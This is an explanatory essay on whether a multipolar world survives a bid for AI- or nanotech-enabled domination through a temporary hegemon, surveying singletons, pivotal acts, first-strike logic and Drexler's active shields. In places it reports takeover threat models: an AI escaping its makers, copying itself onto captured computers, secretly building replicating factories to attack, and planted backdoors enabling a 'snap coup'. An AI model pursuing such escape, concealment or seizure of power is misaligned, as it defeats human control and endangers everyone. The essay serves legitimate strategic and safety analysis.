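# Stopping a bid for world domination by temporary domination: how stable is a world of several AI powers?

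## How the scenario runs, and the terms it needs

A temporary hegemon is an actor that dominates the world to stop another actor from doing so, and intends to give up its dominance afterwards. The idea comes up in discussions of very advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and self-replicating manufacturing, because either technology might give one government, company or AI system a lead that ordinary armies and alliances could not check. A world of several powers might then survive a bid for domination only if one of them ruled the others for a while.

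### The order of events

The scenario starts when one actor, the first mover, gains AI far better than anybody else's, and perhaps also factories that can build more factories. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) gathers the views of experts who think such a lead would reinforce itself, an outlook it calls the dominance doctrine. These experts argue that once AI systems can do most or all of the work of AI research, progress will depend on the quality of the best available systems and no longer on the supply of human experts. Whoever has the best systems will improve them fastest, so the gap can only grow, at a rising pace, and even a small initial lead could become impossible to close. Shortages of chips or electricity might slow this down, but AI could work on those too.

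Next the first mover disarms its rivals or absorbs them. Amadori and colleagues list several means of doing this, including missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate, coordinated swarms of drones, and automated industry that could multiply production. A first mover with these could shut down every other AI programme, by threat or by force. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the worry that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might also find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could thwart such methods.

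Disarmament does not have to look like war. In one story from *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay about how AI may shift power among states, other nuclear powers discover the leader's project before it is finished. The leader offers them token concessions. They underestimate the danger and do not seriously sabotage the project, and the leader uses the extra months to complete its advantage.

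Absorption could also go faster than human conquest ever has. *Paths to singleton*, a framework for comparing arguments about how AI might gain power, includes a simple model in which an agent that conquers another gains all of its resources. A human conqueror can seize land and machines but loses the skills of the people he kills. An AI system could copy itself onto captured computers, so each conquest would give it more resources for the next. Potential victims could rig their hardware to become useless on capture. They could also negotiate a surrender in which the winner agrees to devote part of the combined resources to the loser's aims.

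At some point another actor, the second mover, gains comparable means. The time by which it trails the first mover is the lag. In this scenario, defending its own territory is not enough, because the first mover can draw on the energy and materials of the rest of the planet. The second mover would fall further behind even if its border held. For software, there may be no border to defend. The Center for War/Peace Studies (CWPS 2025) expects that competing AI powers would each infiltrate everywhere and try to disable the others at once.

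The second mover has to find the first mover's forces wherever they are, disable them, and keep them from growing back. This requires watching everyone else's territory and sometimes entering it. An actor that set out only to prevent domination now has the powers of a world ruler.

The fear of forces that multiply faster than anyone can hunt them down comes largely from the idea of the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that would build products atom by atom and could copy itself. After forty doublings, one assembler would become about a trillion. Such growth favors whoever starts first. Suppose the stock doubles every T days and the second mover starts L days late with the same equipment. The first mover then has 2^(L/T) times as many machines for as long as both keep doubling. A week's lag means a ratio of 128 to 1 if T is one day, but less than 1.2 to 1 if T is thirty days. Growth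 would stop when energy or raw material ran out, which would help the second mover only if the first had left some unused.

Nobody has built an assembler, and the scenario does not strictly need one: robot factories that build robot factories would follow the same formula with a larger T. Assemblers remain a standard illustration all the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, usually takes nanotechnology as his example of how a superintelligence could gain overwhelming power without human infrastructure, in a passage that *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* quotes. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most mental work as well as people can.)

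### How it could end

The contest can end with several powers again, with one power in permanent control, or with a ruinous standoff.

A return to several powers requires the second mover to win and then give up its dominance. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes something close to the second step, with a state that has an unchallengeable lead choosing to give all humans roughly equal input into the future. But that state was ahead from the start and had no rival's bid to defeat.

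Either mover can end up with permanent control. If the second mover acts too late, the first keeps the power it has taken. If the second acts in time, wins and then keeps control, it rules the world in place of the first, perhaps better.

A standoff follows if neither side can remove the other. EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may be much harder than destruction, so two actors could each be strong enough to wreck the world but not to rule it. The Cold War shows that rivals can live for decades in roughly that position. But CWPS doubts that deterrence between AI powers would become stable, since new forms of attack would come much faster than they did with nuclear weapons.

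*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives one person's guesses at how likely such endings are. There is a two-thirds chance that the leading project tries for sole control, and a one-quarter chance that such an attempt avoids existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The remaining one-third chance is for an attempt at a multipolar outcome, which has a three-quarters chance of avoiding catastrophe. Together, these guesses imply about a 17 per cent chance of one dominant nation, 25 per cent of several powers and 58 per cent of catastrophe, chiefly because AI systems take over while nations compete.

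The last figure bears on the scenario's assumption that each mover controls its own AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that if a mover does not, the AI might itself end up at the top of the hierarchy, and its makers' promises to step down would then be worth little.

### Singletons and multipolar orders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the word "singleton" for the outcome with one power in control. His paper *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

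A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nothing else could thwart. Bostrom even includes a moral code, provided that its followers favour one another and that enough people follow it to make joining worthwhile for the rest. A singleton can be diverse inside, as a liberal democracy is. But a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

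All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. A person might therefore oppose the capture of the future by a small group and still want a singleton, as Bostrom (2017) says in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*.

Bostrom's main worry is a bad singleton. When a single state goes wrong, others can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or set it an example, but a singleton has no outside states to do any of this. Bostrom also saw a dilemma for a second mover. Imposing a singleton on a world where opponents have significant power could be costly and risky, and in some situations so could trying to prevent one.

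A multipolar order is one with several powers, none able to impose its will on all the others. *The Polarity Problem* describes a large population of superintelligences that coordinate and compete, while most discussion of the present contest concerns two or three governments. Such an order need not last. *Paths to singleton* calls humanity's current situation potentially unstable, and Bostrom compares a world of many AIs with seventeenth-century Europe, where small principalities sought safety by joining a strong coalition.

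### When a lead is decisive

An actor needs a decisive strategic advantage, a term Bostrom used in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, to create a singleton by force. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, quotes Bostrom's definition: a "level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination". Takahashi's own definition is stricter and requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents. The advantage needed also depends on the era. According to the EA Forum, a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

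*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* adds a condition, counting an actor as having the advantage only if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own. The essay's historical parallel is the early Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several hawks, including senior officers, favoured a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up, but the idea never got past a strategy exercise. By the essay's test, the American lead was therefore not decisive, and the Soviet Union became a nuclear power without first having to dominate the world.

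If the first mover already has a decisive advantage in Takahashi's strict sense, no second mover can succeed. The second mover therefore has to act earlier, while the first mover's lead is large enough to threaten everyone but not yet decisive. Takahashi allows for such an interval, since an actor may gain a temporary lead by chance, and that lead becomes decisive if the actor makes enough progress before the others catch up.

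### What "semi-stable" means

Call a multipolar order semi-stable if it survives a bid for domination only when some rival briefly becomes dominant to defeat the bid.

A stable order needs no such ruler. Its members repel the aggressor together, or each holds out alone, and none is ever supreme. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* sketches how this could work among AI systems, with a lattice of agents that all punish violations of norms against destruction. Each system has reason to support the lattice because it could not hope to overthrow it. This depends on favourable conditions, including that defence is not much harder than attack, and the essay expresses doubt that they hold.

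An unstable order never recovers from the first successful bid for domination. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* comes close to this view, calling it implausible that several groups could each hold a decisive advantage at different times without any of them using it to entrench itself. Similar confident predictions have failed before. A commenter on *Pause at least after unipolarity* recalls Bertrand Russell's 1950 forecast that the world would see a global war, a world government or a population collapse by 2000. There were still several powers in 2000, although none of them had had superintelligence to use in a bid for domination.

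Mathematicians use "semi-stable" in a different sense, for an equilibrium that attracts from one side and repels from the other. For example, the equation dx/dt = x² has an equilibrium at x = 0. If x starts slightly below zero, it rises slowly back towards zero, but if it starts slightly above, it grows to infinity. The political case is only loosely analogous, because its outcome depends on whether a rival appears in time and later resigns, and returning to balance requires a second departure from it, possibly larger than the first.

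In writing about AI, the phrase can also mean a small group of AIs that compete with one another in a rough balance. This is a more or less stable oligopoly, and it involves no temporary ruler.

### Where the scenario comes from

No author seems to have set out the whole sequence in one place. Its parts come from work on nanotechnology and security, AI strategy, game theory and international relations. *Paths to singleton* comes close. It describes an agent that foresees a possible singleton and makes an extraordinary investment to capture it "or to prevent others from doing the same", which gives the second mover a motive. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised assemblers in the 1980s, contributed the idea of a leading force that would use its head start to build lasting defences. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes a state that disarms itself, which is a version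 of the resignation.

People who take the scenario seriously disagree about three things. The first is whether the second mover can act before the first mover's lead becomes too large to overcome. The second is whether attack is easier than defence. If defence is easier, the second mover may be able to protect itself and its allies without ruling anybody. The third is whether a temporary ruler would step down. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives some reason to doubt this, observing that the winner will no longer have an incentive to share power once superintelligence exists.

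## The case for acting first and dominating

Some writers on AI think it would be too late to respond once an attack had begun. A hostile first mover with far better AI might win within days, or before anyone noticed a contest. On this view, a well-meaning actor should use whatever lead it has to stop everyone else from acquiring the means of domination before anyone attacks.

### Why a later response might fail

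*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gives the best-known version of the argument. The hostile first mover in it is an AI that has escaped its makers' control. Most of the reasoning would apply just as well to a government with an obedient AI, because it concerns what a very capable system could do and how soon others would have one.

Yudkowsky's first argument is about speed. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. He concludes that AI need not level off at human ability, and that nothing guarantees people time to react. Go has fixed rules and a computer can play it millions of times, so this is weak evidence about how fast an AI could master war or manufacturing. But the argument assumes only that nobody can count on a slow contest.

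Speed would matter less if the AI still needed human power stations and factories, but in Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example it would not need them. The AI would get people who did not know what they were making to assemble a first microscopic factory. The factory's products would multiply using sunlight and air, spread around the world unseen, and strike everywhere at once, leaving no time to mobilise.

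He calls the example a lower bound. He thinks existing analyses of such machines are detailed enough to show that physics permits them, so a superintelligence could do at least this well and might do better by some method nobody has imagined. Showing that an AI would choose another weapon therefore would not refute him. A stronger objection would be that every route to such power takes years of visible construction, because a rival could then see the attack coming.

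Engineers usually learn from their failures. Yudkowsky thinks the first serious failure with a system this powerful would kill everybody, so its makers have to succeed on what he calls the "first critical try".

Nobody would need to dominate the world if all developers agreed not to build such systems, but Yudkowsky thinks an agreement among the leading ones would only delay the danger. GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI, are widely available, and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. He roughly estimates that two years after one actor can destroy the world, five more will be able to. He thinks only a complete, worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software would remove this deadline. Building a weak, harmless system would not help, because it would not stop a competitor who is six months behind.

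Yudkowsky concludes that the first careful developers must perform a pivotal act, a single action that permanently changes the situation, in this case by preventing anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs. He does not advocate this, but uses it to indicate roughly how much power the real act would need, and because he expects every act that would work to stay outside respectable political discussion.

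He also argues that a mild act would not be enough. If a weak, safe system could stop every rival project, people could do the same thing today without it. A system that can stop them must therefore be dangerous. Its makers also could not practise by failing a thousand times to burn the world's GPUs, because people would notice.

*AGI Ruin* argues that only a pivotal act would work, but also that an attempt made with present methods would probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky thinks nobody is on course to build a system safe enough for the task, even though he would accept any system with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

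A pivotal act need not mean permanent rule. A list of pivotal events, *launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*, includes preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, "in the nice case, only temporarily". But even temporary prevention has to last until someone finds a safer course. Destroying the world's GPUs while leaving the chip factories standing would gain only a delay, so the actor would then have to police the whole world for new chips and destroy those too.

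An engineer in an online discussion of pivotal acts doubted that even a superintelligence could carry one out quickly. Chip-destroying robots would need new processors, power supplies and machines to make them, all of which somebody has to build and debug. Standard electronic components took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive before the chip shortage of the early 2020s, and some took a year or more during it. Sabotage by software is seldom complete either. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably had two states behind it and had only one known target, yet it destroyed perhaps a tenth of the centrifuges. A pivotal act has to reach every rival. However, slow construction would also delay a hostile AI, so the engineer's point makes a pivotal act seem less necessary as well as less feasible.

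### Winning, or keeping others from winning

Benjamin Ross Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* describes a similar race without assuming that anyone's AI is out of control. Hoffman considers three possibilities. A singleton may be infeasible or take more resources than it is worth. It may be so easy to create that one arises from ordinary growth without anyone intending it. Or it may be feasible only with extraordinary effort. The extraordinary investment mentioned earlier, made to win a singleton or deny it to others, makes sense only in the last case.

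Actors without foresight do whatever makes them grow fastest in the short run. An actor with foresight might give up income and put all of its AI's work into improving the AI, hoping for a lead that nobody could close. It might also spend resources on slowing another actor's rise. Once several actors have foresight and expect the others to have it too, each can choose between cooperation, competition and war by considering how the others would respond.

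Hoffman also explains why a stronger actor might not be safe. Moving resources from trade to war takes time and money, so a weaker AI that had specialised in conflict might take the resources of a much stronger one that had neglected its defences. All the AIs would be better off if they only traded, but the first to retool for conflict gains a substantial advantage. The others could agree to punish any aggressor. This might deter most attacks, but it would fail if the aggressor could first seize enough resources to fight them off.

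Preventing someone else from taking over the world can be worth almost as much effort as taking it over. Beren Millidge's *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) points out that under a singleton, wealth and property would survive only at the ruler's whim. Even an actor that had no wish to rule and was content with its present share of the world could lose all of it if someone else succeeded, so it would have reason to spend heavily on stopping them.

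Hoffman's framework does not settle which of the three possibilities is real. It also treats every established singleton as stable, so it does not cover a ruler who takes power in order to give it up.

### If the AI does what its owners want

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Seth Herd, 2024) argues that the danger would remain even if engineers solved alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. The first very capable systems will probably take orders, because the people who run AI projects like power and because obedience looks easier to engineer than good values. The safety of such a system would depend on who gives the orders.

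Herd expects AI to improve gradually enough that its first owners could not stop rivals simply by melting the world's GPUs. They would have to hack into other projects and then monitor everyone to prevent new ones. An attempt might fail or set off a nuclear war. Private owners might also lack the nerve to take over the world. Governments might have the nerve, but they would run a greater risk of escalation. If nobody acts, the technology spreads, and sooner or later one of its many owners tells an AI to hide, build self-replicating factories underground or far from Earth, make itself more intelligent, and attack when ready.

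Herd compares the result to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others, but everyone does worse if all betray than if nobody does. Players who repeat the game can punish a betrayal in the next round. Herd's version has only one round, because the first to attack probably wins for good. The number of players also keeps growing.

Herd grants that the world has so far survived a similar standoff with nuclear weapons, though only nine states have taken part. After two days of discussion with readers, Herd concluded that a handful of governments with superintelligent AI might coexist for a time, but not indefinitely unless the AIs found ways of cooperating that no human has thought of. The discussion also changed Herd's forecast that the first owners would hold back. Herd now expects them to attempt a pivotal act before the technology spreads, even at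 great risk, because the alternative will look so bad to them. Herd hopes they will declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits widely, and use their AI to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible.

One commenter said the argument contradicts itself. A first attack that succeeds and prevents all others is a pivotal act, so if the first attacker wins, a pivotal act works. If a pivotal act is too hard, the first attacker cannot stop a later rival either. Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be bloody, and that decent people will put off a bloody act longer than others will. A good person's first order is not "Hide and build a robot army", so the worst person in an open contest is the most likely to win it.

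That is a strong reason for scrupulous actors to move early, if they can tell that they are scrupulous. It doesn't help outsiders identify them, because people with bad intentions can give the same reason and may sincerely believe it.

### The version for governments

The dominance doctrine applies this argument to states. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI improved fast enough. The doctrine differs from Yudkowsky's view mainly in assuming that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to control it.

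Some who hold the doctrine hope that a coalition of democracies led by the United States will get so far ahead that it can negotiate instead of attacking. In Aschenbrenner's plan, the coalition would wait until its victory was clear, then offer China and other adversaries a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, its adversaries would accept rules against the spread of superintelligence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has described a hopeful outcome as an "eternal 1991", with democracies holding the upper hand as they did when the Soviet Union fell.

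Amadori and colleagues observe that these writers do not confidently predict a coalition victory and regard China as a serious contender. Staying ahead is therefore a "competitive imperative", necessary for the best chance of winning but not guaranteed to be enough. The same imperative applies to China, so a Chinese strategist who accepted the doctrine would have to recommend the same race, and would have little reason to wait for an offer from a coalition that had already won.

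Even if a state won, its government might not stay in charge. Whoever controlled the superintelligence could override an elected legislature or an army, and an engineer or a foreign hacker might have planted a hidden way to control it. Amadori and colleagues call this danger a "snap coup". A state that took power honestly planning to give it back could lose it to its own staff first.

### Defence that looks like attack

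If it is too late to respond once the first mover is active, the second mover has to act before its rivals have done anything hostile. It can judge them only by what they can do, or soon will be able to do. This makes every capable actor a potential target, including those that fear domination and would never attempt it, and gives each of them a reason to strike.

Even an actor that prefers a lasting balance of power to ruling the world can have reason to attack first. Suppose it values the balance at 3, ruling at 2 and living under a rival at 0, and that whoever attacks first wins. Attacking gets it 2, while waiting gets it an expected 3(1 − q), where q is the chance that somebody else attacks. Attacking is therefore better once q is more than one third. An actor with only one rival would need to be very suspicious to think the risk that high, but with eight rivals, each with an independent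 5 per cent chance of attacking, q is about 34 per cent.

Unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, this actor would prefer to keep the peace if it trusted the others. But the others can make the same calculation, and their estimate of q goes up when they see the actor prepare.

An actor's preparations would not reassure its rivals, because they would look the same whether it meant to disable them and then retire or to rule forever. In either case it would hide its best systems, stockpile chips, find ways into foreign networks, and develop forces that could strike without warning. The difference is in what it intends to do after winning, and a rival that waits to find out gives up the chance to resist.

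Supporters of the strategy know that rivals would react. Aschenbrenner wants to offer his deal partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage by states that see they are losing. Participants in an online discussion of AI and international security argued that the capacity to defeat every other state at once is unlikely to appear overnight, and that other states will act to protect themselves in the meantime. One participant argued that the only sensible move for an actor with a large but temporary advantage is to attack, because waiting lets people with other values catch up and perhaps control the future. Another answered that states afraid of an attack would follow the same logic.

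### What the plan does to those who hold it

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objects to the plan but accepts much of the reasoning behind it. He agrees that AI could cause human extinction, and that one careful project would not be enough if the world let all the others continue. Critch (2022) argues in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, as he did in an earlier essay, that merely intending a pivotal act does harm long before anyone can perform one.

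Part of the harm comes from frightened rivals. If a laboratory plans to burn the world's GPUs, every other laboratory has reason to fear that such a drastic act might destroy the world by mistake. They will rush to carry out their own pivotal acts first, and will take more risks to do so. The laboratory cannot easily keep its plan secret, because staff leave and talk.

The plan also requires the laboratory to hire people willing to break into other companies' property and ignore national borders for the greater good. Critch points out that an employer could not feel safe with such people, since one might walk out with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company for a different greater good. As the group grew, an attitude of "us against the world" would be hard to maintain, and new recruits with ordinary opinions would start to look like outsiders. If the group obtained a powerful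 technology, its members would feel pressure to use it quickly, before a competitor could stop them.

Critch offers no case histories to support these predictions about how organisations behave. The point about rivals needs little support, however, because it follows from the argument for pivotal acts. If it is rational to strike first at anyone who might soon destroy the world, then a laboratory that announces a plan for a pivotal act becomes a target by the same reasoning.

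Critch would keep the goal but divide up the work. Several states and companies might each build part of a worldwide "AI immune system", such as more secure networks, or devices that use an electromagnetic pulse to disable computers running a rogue AI. He calls this a pivotal process, which could happen piece by piece without any single owner controlling all of it. Companies could help by showing influential outsiders what their systems can do, which would make regulation easier to win. He thinks humanity should have the means to shut down dangerous hardware in an emergency, but that AI developers are the wrong people to plan for it.

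Yudkowsky answered that the immune system was vague enough to hide the same coercion. He argued that somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world, and asked what violence Critch had in mind for countries that refused. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening any real solution would be. Another commenter thought a pulse device would amount in practice to an explosive warhead, so a false alarm might send a missile into Russia or China.

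Others doubted that persuasion would work. Telling a worried developer that the task belongs to the United Nations does no good if the developer cannot make the United Nations care. As a test, one sceptic proposed first getting governments to ban gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous, because that should be vastly simpler.

The replies show that a shared process would need force somewhere, but they answer Critch's point about fear less well. A country that installs its own part of a system, under its own laws, has less reason to strike first than one that expects a foreign laboratory to disable its computers. The remaining dispute is whether enough governments would agree before a hostile actor was ready.

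Critch was relieved in 2022 that no successful AI laboratory seemed to be planning a pivotal act on its own. Amodei has since written that democracies may be able to turn superior AI into a "durable advantage". This suggestion is much milder than burning GPUs, and it concerns states rather than laboratories, but that might not reassure a government at a disadvantage.

### Whether one supreme power is inevitable

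The case for acting first is stronger if someone will end up dominant anyway. A 2026 essay argues that the world will probably become unipolar, with one power or coalition dominant, within a lifetime, and it urges a long halt in AI development once that happens. Its main argument is that the alternative would require hostile great powers to keep building better AI forever, and to carry their weapons into space, without any of them ever gaining a decisive lead and using it.

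The essay's author thinks that even a successful treaty would end in unipolarity. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Somebody would still have to deal with nuclear powers that refused to disarm and small states that learned to make biological weapons. People could in theory protect themselves by living in bunkers or having defensive machines injected into their bodies, but the author expects voters to reject both and ask why nobody stops the weapons at their source. The treaty's members would then intervene against anyone who refused to join, and the coalition would have a monopoly of force.

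The author finds the prospect of seizing power alarming and is not calling for it, would prefer an early halt by agreement, and hopes that any coalition will be as broad as possible and offer fair terms to countries outside it. If supremacy comes anyway, the winners should stop improving their AI, perhaps for a century, which would end the race but leave their supremacy in place. They could no longer justify continuing by saying that a rival will overtake them. Keeping the peace is also a narrower task than designing a superintelligence, so an AI could be trustworthy enough to keep the peace but far from trustworthy enough to design its successor.

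The author does mention a victor who is unwilling to maintain permanent hegemony, in which case the race might resume and lead to another war. The multipolar order would then have survived one bid for domination because the victor stepped down, but it would face another.

A critic in the discussion, drawing on the AI researcher Richard Ngo, suggested that unipolarity seems natural partly because centralised solutions, such as a single ruler, are easier to imagine than a balance among many powers. The critic cited Bertrand Russell's failed forecast of world government as support.

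One participant, who thinks history favours unipolarity, disputed a remark that systems of many powers have proved durable for both European states and plankton, citing the Holy Roman Empire as a counterexample. Its territory held about 300 sovereign states in 1648 and holds about seven now, nearly all of them in the European Union or NATO. This is consolidation, but only in one region, and several states remain. Worldwide, the recent trend has been towards more states, with United Nations membership rising from 51 in 1945 to 193 today. The participants also disagreed about the year 2000, when the United States had no serious rival. One called this the unipolar order that Russell should have predicted. The essay's author replied that even then the United States could not safely have used force to stop a Chinese AI programme, since China had nuclear weapons and Russia might have intervened.

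Historical counts are weak evidence about a technology that might change what makes large powers possible. Millidge gives more direct reasons to expect several powers: extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns, physical limits slow the growth of computing hardware, and no leading AI developer is far ahead of the others. A later essay on the same site, *Is Endogenous Exploration Sufficient* (2026), considers how powerful a singleton could remain. Competing groups try many different things, and some of them work, but a singleton would have to reproduce this variety inside itself without letting any part become independent. The essay leaves open whether better technology would make that possible.

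If leads stay narrow, acting first loses most of its appeal, because an actor only slightly ahead of its rivals could start a war for control of the world but would have no good reason to expect to win.

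## The case for a temporary leader who builds lasting defences

An actor with a lead could use it to build defences that would keep working after the lead had gone. K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) gives the fullest early account of such a plan. Drexler wrote during the Cold War, mainly about assemblers, and hoped that the democracies would have them before the Soviet Union did. His "leading force", whoever gets assemblers first, would be a first mover with good intentions in the present scenario, so a second mover would have to adapt the plan. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, credits Drexler's book with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular machines that copy themselves.

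### Why Drexler wanted a leader at all

Drexler reaches his plan by rejecting the alternatives. If the democracies banned the research at home, he argues, a more repressive state would take the lead. A worldwide ban would have no obvious cutoff, because modern biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small, useful steps. It would also be nearly impossible to verify. Inspectors can limit a secret nuclear force because reactors are large, but they could not find microscopic machines or a program on somebody's computer.

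Drexler thinks conquest would fail too. One power would have to occupy hostile, nuclear-armed countries. It would then have to give up its own research and watch the whole world for ever, and he doubts that anyone could trust a conqueror to do either.

A balance of power had kept some peace for four decades, and a country could fall several years behind in technology without upsetting it. Drexler writes that with assemblers or advanced AI, "a lag of a single day could be fatal". His later technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) allows a rough check, though only for machines that nobody has built. According to a review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the book proposes production systems that double their own stock in less than 10,000 seconds, or under three hours. At that pace, a one-day lead would mean about 400 times as many machines, for as long as materials last.

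Drexler takes joint development with the Soviet Union more seriously. Engineers on both sides would share a goal and the language of mathematics, so he thinks joint development might be no harder to arrange than arms control. But he compares two equally equipped powers to gunmen who have already drawn their weapons, because whoever shoots first can eliminate the other's threat. Equality would be safe only if both sides also had a shield.

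### From the first assembler to the shield

The leading force starts by containing its own machines. Drexler expects this to be fairly easy, because engineers can leave out the features that would let a replicator evolve. He worries more about theft, because thieves are intelligent, and proposes giving people less reason to steal.

The leader would hand out limited assemblers, which build only what their makers programmed them to build and copy themselves a fixed number of times or not at all. People could have cheap houses, computers and medical devices without owning a machine that could build a weapon. Drexler says that reprogramming the machines would take special equipment that only assemblers could build, so the limits would hold against people without advanced tools, but a rival with its own assemblers could presumably get round them.

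Scientists and engineers need more freedom than that, so they would get sealed assembler laboratories. Drexler pictures an object the size of a thumb that plugs into a computer. The working space at its centre is no wider than a human hair but has room for millions of assemblers. Layers of sensors and a diamond shell surround it, and a charge burns the contents if anyone breaks in. The user can build anything inside, including a dangerous replicator, but only information can leave. A useful design would go through a public safety review, and limited assemblers could then make it for everyone.

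The leader might also divide the work of making the first assemblers so that nobody knew more than a small part of it, and then destroy the records. It would lose little by destroying them, because the crude protein machines it had used would already be obsolete.

All these measures only gain time. Drexler expects some independent group to succeed eventually, because people want power. Stopping everyone indefinitely would take policing on a totalitarian scale, and he thinks that if anything like a modern government did the policing, it would be about as dangerous as what it was meant to prevent.

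While the delay lasts, the leading force has what Drexler calls a "temporary but overwhelming military advantage". If the outcome of an arms race looks doubtful, he expects the leader to use its strength to make sure that no opponent catches up. This step amounts to dominance. Drexler says very little about how the leader would carry it out, but his case depends on its effect. A shield facing an equal power might have to withstand the resources of half a continent. If nobody has caught up, the shield has to deal only with what an attacker can gather in secret inside the territory it protects, which makes its work more like a police force's than an army's.

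The last step is to build the active shields, automated systems that hunt dangerous replicators. Drexler prefers these to walls or distance because a wall that keeps out small replicators will still fail against a large, organised attack, and a single breach could be fatal.

### Why a shield might work

Drexler's main evidence comes from biology. Cells use enzymes to fight viruses, and white blood cells fight bacteria. After a billion years of this arms race, molecular machines still defend organisms against molecular replicators. He admits that defences have often failed, but he thinks the successes suggest that nothing about replicators makes defence impossible.

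He also asks why we should expect defenders to lose when both sides use similar machines. The defender is already in place, knows the ground, and has stockpiles and allies. Once it recognises an attack, it can draw on all of these, much as an immune system draws on the whole body to fight a germ.

The comparison with immune systems is less reassuring for a planet than for a species, because a species can lose many animals to a plague and recover when the survivors breed. There is only one Earth, so no one could improve its shield after losing the planet. Drexler needs defences that work the first time, which evolution has no record of producing.

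He proposes finding the failures beforehand through testing. Engineers, hackers, biologists and automated design systems would invent threats and shields inside sealed laboratories and set them against each other in a long series of tiny battles. His model is EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that evolved successful fleets for a naval war game. Promising shields would then be tested in Earthlike environments in space.

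The leader would have time for this if its design systems were fast enough. Drexler supposes that automated engineering might work a million times faster than human engineers. One year of it would then yield a million years' worth of design, perhaps enough to find a defence against every physically possible attack. This requires both that speed and a year in which to use it. Faster design would also not shorten the tests in space.

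Some readers who shared Drexler's fears found his remedy, active shields, alarming. One of them, in a proposal published by Nanotechnology Now (2004), called the shields "seemingly suicidal" but admitted having had no viable alternative at first. This writer later proposed a "superswarm", described it as also insane in its way, and thought that settling other planets seemed a surer path to survival than either.

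### If hostile replicators are already loose

Drexler grants that a dangerous replicator is simpler to design than a shield that can stop every kind of replicator. For a period, therefore, people will be able to build the threat but not the defence. Limited assemblers, sealed laboratories and secrecy are meant to get the leading force through this period before anyone else has assemblers. A second mover would have to build its shield after this plan had failed.

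Many of the advantages on Drexler's list would then shift to the first mover, which would have the prepared positions and the stockpiles, at least in the territory it had taken. Its forces would also have far more resources than anyone could gather in secret. At the doubling time in *Nanosystems*, one machine could become a trillion in less than five days. A shield that was already everywhere might meet a new replicator while there were only a few copies, whereas a shield started late would have to clear an enormous population while still building up its own numbers.

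The second mover would also start with less design work done, though this gap might shrink relative to the total. If both sides' engineering ran a million times faster than human engineering, a one-day lag would put the second mover about 2,700 years of work behind. But after thirty days, it would have done 97 per cent as much as the first mover. The ratio between the two sides' machine counts, however, would stay the same while both kept doubling. A late defender might therefore have a good design and still lose because it had too few machines to carry it out.

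It would also have to skip most of the testing. If the shield replicates itself, a mistake in its hurried design could leave the world with a second kind of hostile machine.

An actor that expected to come second could reduce these problems by designing and testing shields before anyone bid for domination. It might even spread them in advance, if other countries allowed it. Drexler's argument supports this preparation much better than it supports a rescue that starts after the attack.

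### Who would command the shield

Drexler wanted shields that could not serve as weapons. His example is a system in space that fires only when it detects a massive flight of missiles. It could not enforce a blockade, and it would run without daily orders from a general. Its designers could also make it unable to identify whose missiles it was shooting at. Drexler compares it to a sea or a mountain range, which protects the countries on both sides.

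The shield's builders could let other governments inspect important designs, components and stages of production to show them what it would and would not do. Drexler thinks this need not give away the technology, because people can know what a device does without knowing how to make it. Rival powers might also build the shield together.

Missiles are unusually easy to detect because a thousand launches are hard to mistake for anything else. A small weapons factory, however, may look much like one that makes medical devices, so a shield against secret stockpiles would have to inspect what people were making everywhere it operated. Drexler rejected universal policing by governments as roughly as dangerous as the replicators. His shield would carry out much of the same surveillance, although a machine with narrow rules might never send anyone most of the data it collected.

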